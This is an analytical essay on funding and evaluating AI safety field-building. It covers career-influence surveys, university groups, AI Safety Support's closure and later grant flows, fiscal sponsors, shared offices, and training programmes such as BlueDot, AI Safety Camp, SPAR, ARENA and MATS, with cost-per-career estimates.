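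Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop his research plans and found some of his first colleagues. He also called his personal grants very important, because they removed his worries about money and gave him confidence. He is better placed than anyone to judge, although he was looking back on a success and talking to one of MATS's main funders. His account makes it likely that Apollo needed MATS, but it doesn't settle whether he would have joined MATS without the stipend.

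Bergal says she selected these people partly for their stories. Two of the nine make grants at Coefficient Giving, and three more work in field-building or outreach. Recruits who go on to recruit others may multiply the effect again, but only if enough of the people eventually recruited do the research or policy work.

Some recruits also leave other useful work. One commenter had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their background, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. Two successes can't show that such moves are usually worthwhile. Someone who thinks AI could soon kill everyone will set *w* close to zero for almost any other job, while someone who doubts this could reasonably conclude that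 the doctors were doing more good before.

### The surveys of 2020 and 2023

Bergal's main evidence that recruiters can change people's careers comes from two surveys by her team. Rose published the results of the earlier one in a series of posts, beginning with *Introduction & Takeaways*. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who mostly worked, or wanted to work, on longtermist causes, including AI and biosecurity. Staff and their advisers invited people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, a very high rate for a survey that took most of them about three hours.

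The 329 respondents to the 2023 survey included employees of AI companies, staff of important technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their current career path. They could write anything, including "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", and the team then sorted the answers into groups by hand.

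| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS, then SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course, a forerunner of BlueDot's courses | 5 | 2% |

Overall, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. This is better evidence than a handful of stories, because respondents were free to name other influences, such as a parent, a teacher or a novel. Field-building very likely affected at least some people's careers.

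Each respondent could give up to four answers, so although 25% named university groups, the groups don't necessarily deserve 25% of the credit. If everyone gave four, the 82 answers naming university groups were about 6% of the 1,316 total. In 2020, only about half the answers to a similar question had a clear connection to effective altruism or related ideas. The rest included things like a supportive family or a naturally open mind.

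The 2020 respondents also gave a lot of credit to particular people. Among answers naming a specific person, organisation, piece of writing or discussion group, Rose's team found that about 40% of the credit went to organisations, 30% to conversations and other direct contact with individuals, 15% to writing, and 10% to groups and online forums. Some individuals got as much credit as whole organisations. Rose had thought that a few projects might have over 100 times as much impact as the rest, but the credit was spread much more evenly than that.

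Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to anyone in the effective altruism community, produced a similar list. Respondents most often chose personal contact with other members, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups. So the popularity of 80,000 Hours and groups isn't just a result of whom Open Philanthropy invited to its survey. However, both surveys reached people who had stayed in the community.

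### Why the percentages can't give the size of the effect

Rose describes the 2020 data as mostly about success stories. The survey included very few people who began moving towards this work and then turned away, and nobody who had been put off completely by a bad experience. The 2023 sample has much the same gap, since Bergal's team surveyed people who worked in the field or seemed likely to.

The surveys can't show what university groups achieve, because they don't include how many group members didn't enter the field or how many similar students entered it without a group. For example, if 100 of the 400 people in a field name a university group as a major influence, the share is 25% whether those 100 came from groups with 500 members or 20,000. The share is the same even if 90 of them would have entered the field without a group.

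Respondents could also name an influence without considering it decisive. In 2020, they were told to list their influences without worrying yet about whether something else would have had the same effect, which later questions covered separately. People may also forget a dull but necessary influence and remember an exciting one, or credit a group because they made friends there after choosing a career.

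The 60% could be much too high. Bergal warns that her team found the 2023 respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, which would tend to supply people who valued field-building. She also notes that respondents knew Open Philanthropy was running the survey, which may have reminded them of programmes it funded. She says the team tries to correct for these effects when it uses the data, but she doesn't publish a corrected figure.

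The results are also old. They mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new, so its 2% doesn't show how the programme performs now. For the same reason, the survey offers little support for the team's current grants to MATS and BlueDot, which have to be justified by later evidence about the programmes' participants. The survey supports university groups, 80,000 Hours and the conferences more directly, at least as they were four to six years ago.

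Bergal concludes that past field-building has had large and predictable effects. The surveys make it plausible that the effects were large for some people. Showing that they were predictable requires different evidence, because a funder can only predict the effect of a new programme by knowing how often such programmes fail.

### University groups

A typical group runs a reading group or introductory course, helps its members apply for fellowships, and takes some of them on retreats to meet professionals. Three of Bergal's nine stories involve the AI safety community at Harvard. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group there and met Shlegeris at a retreat. He then did MATS at Redwood and stayed to work there. Gabriel Wu ate with seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. Older students kept urging him to apply for things, and he later ran the group. Max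 Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but didn't know anyone was working on its risks until he met people who were.

All three say the group made a real difference. Two of them were already worried about advanced AI when they arrived, though Kaufman had assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. A group can be very useful to someone who is already worried without changing their values, because it mostly needs to show them that the work exists and that people like them do it.

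The team has funded groups directly and through other organisations. Open Philanthropy gave the Global Challenges Project $687,589 in March 2023 for work that included a summer programme for group leaders, according to Longterm Wiki's *Global Challenges Project*. The team now supports AI safety groups through Kairos. Bergal thinks university groups are still extremely neglected given what they have achieved.

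The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020), which pays people to organise local and university groups, made one of the few attempts to count a group funder's results. It judged that ten grants in 2019 had produced 64 weak cases of impact, 19 moderate ones and three strong ones, or about one strong case for every three grants. The Centre was assessing its own programme, but the count gives some idea of how often a grant leads to a major success.

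In the 2020 survey, university groups received 65–75% of the credit that respondents gave to effective altruism groups of all kinds. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55%. Rose suggests that groups at universities such as MIT and Princeton, which had received little credit, might have room for much more impact. Some of the difference arose because several groups at leading universities started only in 2016 or later. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the group they credited, so organising may have mattered more to them than the meetings.

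MIT's undergraduates, however, were about twice as likely to end up among the respondents as those of Oxford or Cambridge, even though its groups received little credit. Perhaps students with the right interests often enter the field without a strong local group. The evidence for this is weak, because it depends on about 15 people, MIT teaches mostly technical subjects, and its students can easily attend events at Harvard. Funders could test the idea properly by recording which of a set of similar universities gained a paid organiser in a given year, and counting how many graduates of each entered the field over the next five years. They would need to compare dozens of universities, because very few students enter the field anywhere.

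### Harms and objections

Bergal concedes that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, among the substantial negatives. Her best guess is that the good has clearly outweighed the bad, but this is an overall impression, and she doesn't try to answer the main arguments against it.

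The 2020 survey contains some evidence of people being put off. Respondents were more likely to report bad feelings or bad effects from organisations, writing and groups associated with the rationalists (the online community around LessWrong). Some of these also had a large positive effect overall. The survey would have missed the worst reactions.

In the comments on Bergal's post, one reader argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all exist, loosely speaking, because of efforts to get people to work on existential risk. If those companies count, the reader thought, field-building has probably done great harm by speeding up AI. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must also count the benefits, such as the existence of a community with a long public record of worrying about these risks. Bergal agreed with Habryka, and doubted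 that a world where AI developed more slowly would have used the extra time well, since fewer people would have been thinking about the danger. Neither side can test its view, because that would require knowing what the AI industry would have looked like without these people.

A more practical worry is that training programmes supply AI companies with staff who make their systems more capable. One commenter answered with a hypothetical example. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, because safety research grows by 50% and capabilities research by only 5%. But the world could still become less safe if the extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems closer by more than the extra safety researchers can compensate for. Another commenter raised a harder problem, that some safety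 work makes current AI systems more useful and so speeds up progress, without solving the problems that more powerful systems will bring.

Others asked whether newcomers still have time to contribute. One commenter guessed that perhaps half the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, and therefore favoured putting less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment now. Another replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that helping people understand the situation matters more. Bergal thinks that short timelines weaken the case for working with high school students but not for most other programmes, since she has often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved. Her observation is about the fastest recruits, and neither she nor her critics said how long people typically take.

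Habryka's main objection was that field-building is too mixed a category to defend as a whole. He thinks some of it is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and that the bad undermines what the good has achieved. He would ask whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that standard he might object to programmes that Bergal considers successful. For example, Bergal includes Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, among people doing high-impact work, and in its survey her team counted employees of AI companies as part of the workforce it was trying to build.

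## AI Safety Support and other help for individuals

JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors started AI Safety Support in 2020. It tried to help anyone who wanted to work on AI safety, whereas most courses, fellowships and funders choose among applicants. CivicGraph's *AI SAFETY SUPPORT LTD*, a profile compiled largely from public registers, lists "helping instead of vetting" among the organisation's principles.

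The website went up in May 2020, and the founders registered an association in Australia that October. They announced the organisation the next month and invited newcomers to book a call with either of them. They didn't claim to have all the answers, but thought they could give people a better idea of which careers existed and what to do next.

They also ran online Discussion Days twice a month, each with a talk, an icebreaker and small-group discussions. One was timed for Europe, Africa and the Americas, and the other for Asia, the Pacific, Europe and Africa. They kept a calendar of other groups' events and a list of study guides and research agendas. They helped grow a Slack group where people could find study partners or coordinate their applications to graduate school. They also tried matching people with mentors. The field was so new that a third-year PhD student had enough experience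 to be a mentor. By 2023 their services included a newsletter, free health coaching and fiscal sponsorship.

The project needed donations from the start. By mid-2020, both founders were spending most of their working time on it, the people they helped were mostly students with little or no income, and a large donation they expected was late. By July 2022, AI Safety Support had received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. Neither the founding announcement nor the closing one includes the number of people the project had helped.

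### Why the services stopped

Hepburn announced an indefinite pause in July 2023, in *Shutting down AI Safety Support*. The post gave lack of funding as one reason, but not the only one. When a reader asked whether the cause was burnout or money, Hepburn answered, "Yes, burnt out. Yes, lack of funds." Another commenter blamed only the lack of funding, and added that such projects are hard to restart because people who don't get paid tend to leave.

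AI Safety Support had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. A few days after announcing the pause, Hepburn learned that the fund was also short of money. Hepburn inferred that the application had met the fund's usual standard, since the managers would otherwise have rejected it already. That is plausible, but the fund was also slow to answer other people.

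A few weeks earlier, Hepburn had talked to a potential donor who could have funded the whole organisation for a year. The donor hesitated mainly because the Long-Term Future Fund hadn't decided, and assumed that its managers knew of some problem. Linch's warning about adverse selection encourages roughly this kind of caution, but here it probably misled the donor, because the fund was silent for lack of money. Hepburn thought the donor might have helped both AI Safety Support and the fund if either of them had known.

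Hepburn therefore asked funders for better communication more than for faster decisions. Sending applicants a short message about the shortage would have taken the fund very little effort. It might still have come too late for AI Safety Support, because Hepburn no longer wanted to be in charge when the next grant ran out.

The Slack group stayed open, though Hepburn wanted someone else to take it over. One commenter expected AI Safety Quest, a grassroots project, to take on several of the other services. Another had been hoping that AI Safety Support would eventually sponsor their UK work visa, and said the closure might affect their plans to move. Hepburn's next project was Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor.

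### The charity behind the name

The registered charity, AI Safety Support Ltd, stayed open when the services closed. Hepburn wrote that it would continue to support several other projects. By far the largest of these in the grant records is MATS, the research fellowship. For example, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* describes two grants to the charity for MATS in May 2024. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*, from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, describes another that October.

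| Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | Third MATS cohort | Longterm Wiki |
| April 2023 | $408,971, shared with two other charities | Owain Evans's research on whether AI models understand their own situation | Good Ventures |
| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | Fourth MATS cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $732,631 | MATS, winter 2023–24 | Open Philanthropy |
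| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | MATS 6.0 and 7.0 | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $709,567 | More research time for up to 10 MATS mentors and scholars | Good Ventures |

The MATS grants total $6.6 million, more than 15 times what AI Safety Support had raised for its own work by July 2022. About $3.8 million of the MATS money came after the services had stopped. None of the grants in the table paid for career calls, coaching or Discussion Days. Someone searching Open Philanthropy's grants for AI Safety Support could easily conclude that it was thriving in 2024, although Hepburn had given up on it a year earlier.

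The same records could also make MATS look cheaper than it was. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 scholars, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, so the November 2023 grant comes to about $11,600 per scholar. But MATS also received money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a US charity that supports safety researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $345,000 for MATS by that route in the second half of 2023. MATS's *Financial Transparency* names the Berkeley charity as its fiscal sponsor before 2024 and doesn't mention AI Safety Support. Calculating the cost of a MATS place in those years requires adding up the money from both charities.

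AI Safety Support Ltd also appears to have mostly handled other people's money. Its revenue rose from $154,000 in 2021 to $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023, according to CivicGraph, presumably in Australian dollars. In 2023 it had 2.3 full-time-equivalent staff and gave away $4.7 million, nearly all of it abroad. It held $1.2 million in assets at the end of that year, but CivicGraph puts its net assets at only $27,000, so it owed almost all of the $1.2 million to others or had already committed it.

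It is unclear whether the charity still does this work, and it may have little left to do. CivicGraph still listed it in June 2026 but shows no accounts after 2023. MATS has become an independent charity, and Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* shows that Open Philanthropy was making grants to it directly by March 2025. Another project, Holtman Systems Research, received $269,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund through AI Safety Support Ltd in 2023 but had moved to a different sponsor by 2024.

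### Career advice and directories

Tomasz, the invented physics student, might first need advice on which jobs exist and which he could realistically get. 80,000 Hours gives this kind of advice for free and is funded by donors. Coefficient Giving is a major supporter, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $12,000 in late 2023 and $200,000 in 2024. Because of Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, there is more evidence for 80,000 Hours than for the other services described here, but the survey mostly reached people who had succeeded.

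Once Tomasz knows roughly what he wants to do, he can use the directory AISafety.com to look for a suitable course, group or funder. It sorts organisations by the kind of work they do, such as advocacy, governance or funding. Alignment Ecosystem Development, the non-profit behind it, received $99,330 from the Long-Term Future Fund to support the equivalent of 1.25 full-time people for a year. According to EA Funds' *May 2023 to March 2024*, the non-profit had built, taken over, helped with or maintained about 15 projects, including a map of the field and AI Safety Quest. Bryce Robertson had been working on them full time as a volunteer and wanted a paid role.

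The grant was about $6,600 per project, and *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* says $66,000 of it was for stipends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since recommended $91,000 for the non-profit in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. That is still cheap if many newcomers use its websites, but visitors who find a course there might soon have found it through a search engine anyway. The non-profit could at least test whether its directory affects where people apply, by listing similar courses in a random order and asking the organisers of each how many applicants came from the directory.

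### Fiscal sponsors

Some funders can only give to US public charities, and setting one up is slow and expensive. In *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, Ashgro offers to receive the money on a project's behalf. A typical client might be an independent researcher with a grant, or a new five-person organisation working on AI policy. Ashgro must follow US charity law, so it can't take on a campaign to elect a politician, even one who intends to push for AI safety measures.

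AI Safety Support had needed a sponsor too. Its $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund went through Rethink Charity, whose sponsorship also let donors in the US and Canada make tax-deductible gifts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations include about $1.6 million for projects that Ashgro sponsors, and its 2026 list has about $720,000 so far. Timaeus, a research group that Manifund's regrantors helped start, was due $455,000 through Ashgro in late 2023 and $343,000 in 2024. This fiscal sponsorship let Timaeus accept nearly $800,000 before it was ready to do so itself. By 2025 it had its own corporation to receive the money.

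Without Ashgro, Timaeus would probably have gone to one of the several other charities that do the same job. In that case, Ashgro's contribution was to save Timaeus some delay, fees and frustration. The coordinator of AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, says Ashgro made the project possible by dealing with bureaucracy and helping it pay staff around the world. He is well placed to know, but Ashgro chose to publish his comment.

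If Ashgro's fee were 7%, AI Safety Camp would pay about $16,000 on the $227,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for it in 2026, not counting a matching pledge. This is probably less than the camp would spend to hire someone to do its accounts and payroll. Fees also let a sponsor cover its own costs, so it doesn't have to convince a donor that it changes people's careers. Students can't pay for career calls in the same way, which may help explain why Hepburn went on to run a fiscal sponsor after giving up the advice service.

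### Shared offices and free lodging

Researchers who work alone have no colleagues to discuss early ideas with, and groups with only six months' funding struggle to sign a lease. Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London offer them desks alongside others in the field. According to its launch announcement, LISA opened in September 2023 to support individual researchers and small organisations, and it also houses training programmes. It became a registered charity in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*.

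AI Impacts (2023), a small research organisation, spent a year and a half in an office run by Lightcone before moving into one that FAR.AI had organised for several groups. At the time it was still trying to raise money for the rest of the year. An organisation in that position benefits a good deal from not having to find and furnish its own office.

An office should raise its tenants' productivity enough to justify its cost. Suppose a desk costs $12,000 a year and a researcher costs $100,000. Eight desks cost almost as much as one more researcher, so each tenant has to get about 12% more done for the desks to be the better use of the money. That seems achievable for someone who would otherwise work in a bedroom, but less so for someone leaving a good university department. An office with more suitable applicants than desks could test this by giving out the last few desks by lottery and comparing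 those who got one with those who didn't a year later. Comparing all tenants with everyone else wouldn't show whether the office helped, because offices pick promising people.

An office's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the programmes it houses. Marius Hobbhahn, the MATS alumnus who co-founded Apollo Research, helped found LISA and joined its advisory board. If MATS deserves some credit for Hobbhahn's work, it presumably deserves a little for LISA, which in turn deserves some for the trainees it hosts.

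The Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR), formerly the EA Hotel, offers free lodging in north-west England. AI Safety Support's old website describes its guests as people doing research, remote charity work or self-study, or starting new charities. Someone with modest savings could spend months studying machine learning there without needing an upskilling grant to cover rent.

The centre received $82,000 in 2021 and $224,000 in 2022 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds. In 2026 the fund recommended up to $885,000, including a $239,000 matching pledge. The full $885,000 would pay for 15 of BlueDot's career grants, which average about $59,000. This comparison is a little unfair to the centre, because some of its guests work on other causes. But a donor interested only in AI safety would want to know how many guests move into the field each year, and how many of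 those had another way to pay for their studies.

Free lodging is likely to attract people whom other funders have rejected or never noticed. These people are less likely to succeed than the typical MATS scholar, but those who do succeed would also have been less likely to do so without help. The centre could therefore have a poor success rate and still have a larger counterfactual impact per guest than a more selective programme.

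### Small effects on many people

Suppose a free advice service costs $200,000 a year to run and advises 500 people, raising each person's chance of entering the field from 10% to 11%. It would add five careers at $40,000 each, which is better value than BlueDot's average career grant, even if every grant adds a career.

The service would find this almost impossible to prove. On average, 55 of its 500 clients would enter the field instead of 50, but chance alone would often move the total by six or seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need nearly 15,000 people who got the advice and as many who didn't. At 500 clients a year, the service would need about 30 years to advise that many.

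It could measure an earlier step instead. If the calls raised the share of people who apply for a course within three months from 30% to 40%, about 350 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The service could invite 700 people to sign up, choose half of them at random for a call straight away, and call the others three months later. This wouldn't show that the advice led to careers, but if the calls clearly failed to increase applications, that would be a good reason to stop funding them.

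Surveys of successful people are likely to miss small effects. A directory that was every respondent's fifth most important influence would have got no mentions in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, which asked for only four. MATS spends months with its scholars and has a list of their names, so it can follow them up and claim some credit for what they achieve. An adviser who spent an hour with one of those scholars two years earlier may never hear what happened. Funders looking for a few large successes will also see the case for MATS more easily than the case for advising.

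These services also have relatively few funders to apply to. The funders in Manifund's bulletin that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total for all the funders listed. Coefficient Giving doesn't accept general applications, but its call for field-building proposals is open to this kind of work.

Local groups can run into the same trouble as AI Safety Support. AI Safety - Australia & New Zealand's *Year 2 Funding Proposal* is an urgent request for $121,070 to keep essential operations going for 12 months. The group expected to lose its full-time staff and depend on volunteers if it didn't get the money within two months. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct $30 million a year, which would take about 250 grants of this size, or roughly one every working day.

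## Training programmes and what happened to their participants

Newcomers to AI safety usually encounter four kinds of training programme, in roughly this order: an introductory course, a part-time research project, a technical bootcamp and a full-time fellowship with a mentor. The table gives one example of each, with application figures from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, Kairos, ARENA and MATS (2026).

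| Programme | Format | Round | Applications | Places offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's AI alignment course | Weekly online discussion in a small group | 2022 | 450 | 342 (76%) |
| SPAR | Remote research project, 5–20 hours a week for three months | Autumn 2026 | 6,000 | over 500 expected (at least 8%) |
| ARENA | Full-time bootcamp in London for four or five weeks | May–June 2026 | 571 | 35 (6%) |
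| MATS | Full-time research with a mentor for 12 weeks | Summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 (5%) |

### BlueDot's introductory course

Participants in BlueDot's alignment course do readings and exercises each week, discuss them in a small group with a facilitator, and finish with a project. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, up from 36% on the previous course.

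The course cost about £440 per student in 2022, but that is a poor guide to the current cost because BlueDot has since changed how it runs the course. In 2022, two staff spent two weeks assessing applications, and one spent three months on logistics. BlueDot has since automated most of this work, and by 2024 running a course took about a fifth of one person's time. By then, trained facilitators who led five to ten groups each had also replaced the volunteers BlueDot used to recruit at the last minute.

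In May 2024 BlueDot Impact published a study of what had happened to the 2022 intake. Staff estimated from application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles that 18 of the 342 people offered places were already working on AI safety at the time. They then searched online for signs that each person was doing work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They counted 123 people working roughly full time in the field. BlueDot describes this as a rise from 5% to 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%. BlueDot had no reliable record of which of the 342 attended, so some of the 123 may have taken little or none of the course.

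Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot thinks it helped these people find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or hadn't made plans, and BlueDot believes most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course. That would make the course decisive for up to 19% of the newcomers, about twice the 10% that Gertler supposed for BlueDot's alumni in general.

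At £440 for each of 342 people, the course cost about £150,000. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, or £7,500 for each of the 20 who changed their plans. Either would be very cheap for a career. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made a lot of people think harder about AI, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. Some of the other 85 might also have given up without the course. BlueDot could have learned more about the course's effect by also looking up the 108 applicants who didn't get an offer, although they were presumably less suited to the field.

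BlueDot's newer claim is harder to assess than its 2022 study, which shows how BlueDot counted. BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, stated that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months". For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes, checked what 17 programmes publish about their results. Thomas-Walters could not find BlueDot's definition of an impactful role, the number of graduates or an account of the method.

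### AI Safety Camp and SPAR

AI Safety Camp has run since 2018 and gives newcomers a research project to work on. Most of them live outside the main hubs of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The projects vary more than those in most programmes and have included the mathematics of goal-directed agents, copyright litigation and campaigns to slow down AI.

The camp is also cheap to run. In its appeal for the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp asked for $40,000 to run 25 projects, $70,000 to pay a third organiser and run 35, or $300,000 to run 40 with stipends for participants. That is $1,600, $2,000 and $7,500 per project. Costs are low partly because some of the work has been unpaid. One organiser said they earned nothing for running the ninth edition, which had 150 participants.

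Most of the camp's money comes from individual donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also agreed to match donations made by the end of March 2026. Thomas-Walters says the camp has never had a grant from a major funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the camp in 2025, so this is true only if that fund doesn't count as major.

AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess its impact. In a fundraising appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers reported a preliminary result of $12,000 to $30,000 per new AI safety researcher. They were close to giving up at the time because they were running out of personal savings. Of the 17 programmes in the audit, only the camp has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least favourable estimate.

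Arb also warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some who seemed to make a big step into the field might have done so without the camp. If half of the new researchers would have become researchers anyway, the cost of each additional one would double to between $24,000 and $60,000. That would still be fairly cheap, but it would no longer be clearly better value than BlueDot's career grants, which average about $59,000 and may also go to people who would have entered the field without them.

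A 2021–22 participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, said the camp had influenced their decision to go deeper into AI safety, though less than MATS did. They found this unsurprising because MATS is full time and in person, and thought the camp was probably good value for money. By its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp claimed credit for 43 jobs in AI safety and ten organisations founded by alumni. The ninth edition alone had 150 participants, so most alumni evidently didn't get one of those jobs, but the programme is cheap enough to be worthwhile with few successes.

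SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, has a similar format but is much larger. Mentors who work in the field propose projects, and applicants can apply to as many as they like. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a closing Demo Day where participants present their work to AI safety organisations. SPAR offered just over 80 projects in autumn 2025 and expected to accept more than 200 people. The spring 2026 round had over 130 projects. Kairos, which runs the programme, expected to accept well over 500 people in the round after that.

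The chance of getting into SPAR depends heavily on the project. SPAR says its most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications and its least popular received five. The programme accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 20% of those who applied to three to five. Getting in has probably become harder since then, because applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Kairos says many of the extra applications are weak, but that the number of strong ones has also grown.

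Kairos doesn't give a cost per participant for SPAR. It has kept costs low by running the programme remotely with few staff, and now plans to spend more on computing and on research managers to help inexperienced mentors. Its $50 million from Coefficient Giving also pays for several other programmes, so dividing it by the number of SPAR participants would be misleading.

Kairos found around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants online, and staff checked each match and excluded employers they didn't consider committed to safety. Kairos calls the count conservative. It believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the 80 had taken part in no other organisation's programmes. But someone who had only dealt with Kairos might have joined another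 programme if Kairos hadn't existed. Kairos also didn't report in the announcement how many participants it searched for, but SPAR alone expected over 200 in a single round, so the 80 are probably a modest share.

Bergal and her critics disagreed about whether newcomers still have time to contribute. Kairos used to think its best participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, but now thinks they need five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, with some people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. The estimate covers only the participants Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top tenth at SPAR, so a typical participant may well take longer.

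### ARENA's bootcamp

ARENA teaches the programming skills that technical safety researchers use. Its eighth bootcamp ran at LISA, the shared office in London, from 25 May to 26 June 2026. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spent a week each on interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). They used the last week for their own projects and career advice.

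A typical day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through exercises in pairs, and can ask a teaching assistant for help on Slack when they get stuck. Each evening they fill in a two-minute form, and staff use it to pair them with people they work well with. Most liked working in pairs, but around ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, usually because they felt rushed.

Applicants to ARENA take a coding test and then an interview. ARENA looks for people who have technical ability and are likely to work on safety rather than on AI in general. Its report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, but 35 fits better with its other figures, since eight people couldn't attend and 27 started. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had or were studying for a doctorate, and eight were already working in AI safety or on a fellowship.

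ARENA pays for participants' travel and accommodation but doesn't give them stipends. It thanks Coefficient Giving for its support. The report on the eighth bootcamp doesn't include a cost per participant, but if the £845,790 grant from January 2025 paid for three bootcamps of about 30 people, each place cost roughly £9,400.

Participants in ARENA's bootcamp rated their own abilities out of 10 before and after it. The average rose from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning. They very likely learned a lot, but people often rate their progress generously at the end of a course they enjoyed, and these participants rated their enjoyment at 8.8. When ARENA asked whether their first ratings had been accurate, most said yes, though a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves. A second coding test on the last day would be a more convincing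 measure, especially as everyone took one to get in.

On average, participants thought they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn alone what ARENA taught in four, a saving of about five and a half weeks. ARENA compares the 9.6 weeks with the programme's full five-week length, but the estimate covers only the four taught weeks. The saving was largest for reinforcement learning, where participants estimated that one week of teaching replaced 3.3 weeks of private study. For evaluations, the estimate was only 1.3 weeks of private study. Some participants may have gained more than these figures suggest. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to study the material at all, and another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it by themselves.

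The job results so far reveal little about ARENA's effect, although ARENA calls them an "exceptional return". Six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, but all six had secured them before the bootcamp began. Another six were partway through applying for a job, and two of them had found the opportunity through being at ARENA or LISA. The report counts these two as counterfactual placements, although neither had an offer yet. Eight more were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later, and one was going into a related field.

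A survey on the last day of a bootcamp is too early to measure careers. ARENA says earlier participants have gone on to MATS, Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. A follow-up a year later would show how many participants from each bootcamp go on to organisations like these, though some of the credit would belong to any fellowship they joined in between.

The bootcamp may also help people decide whether the work suits them. Participants' confidence that AI safety was the right field rose from 7.4 to 8.7, compared with a rise of 0.4 at ARENA's previous bootcamp in January and February. ARENA points out that someone who learned in five weeks that they disliked the work would also have benefited.

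### MATS

MATS pays people to do full-time research for 12 weeks under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. Fellows work in Berkeley, in London or remotely. They also get a research manager, talks and workshops. Some can stay on for another six months or more.

MATS assessed its summer 2026 applicants in three stages. An AI model first screened out those who clearly fell short. For the main research track, an AI model scored applicants on their research, technical and communication skills, and the top 600 or so could apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on waiting lists.

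MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, and covers housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing budget total $27,000 per fellow, or $3.2 million for 120 fellows. With housing, staff and offices included, the full cost is probably well above that. Coefficient Giving is one of its main funders.

By early 2026 MATS had supported 446 researchers, according to Ryan Kidd, who co-leads it. The 120 summer fellows should have taken the total past 560. MATS told prospective applicants that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded startups in the field. A recruitment notice gives the same percentages, but only for alumni who finished before 2025, which leaves out recent fellows who have had little time to find a job.

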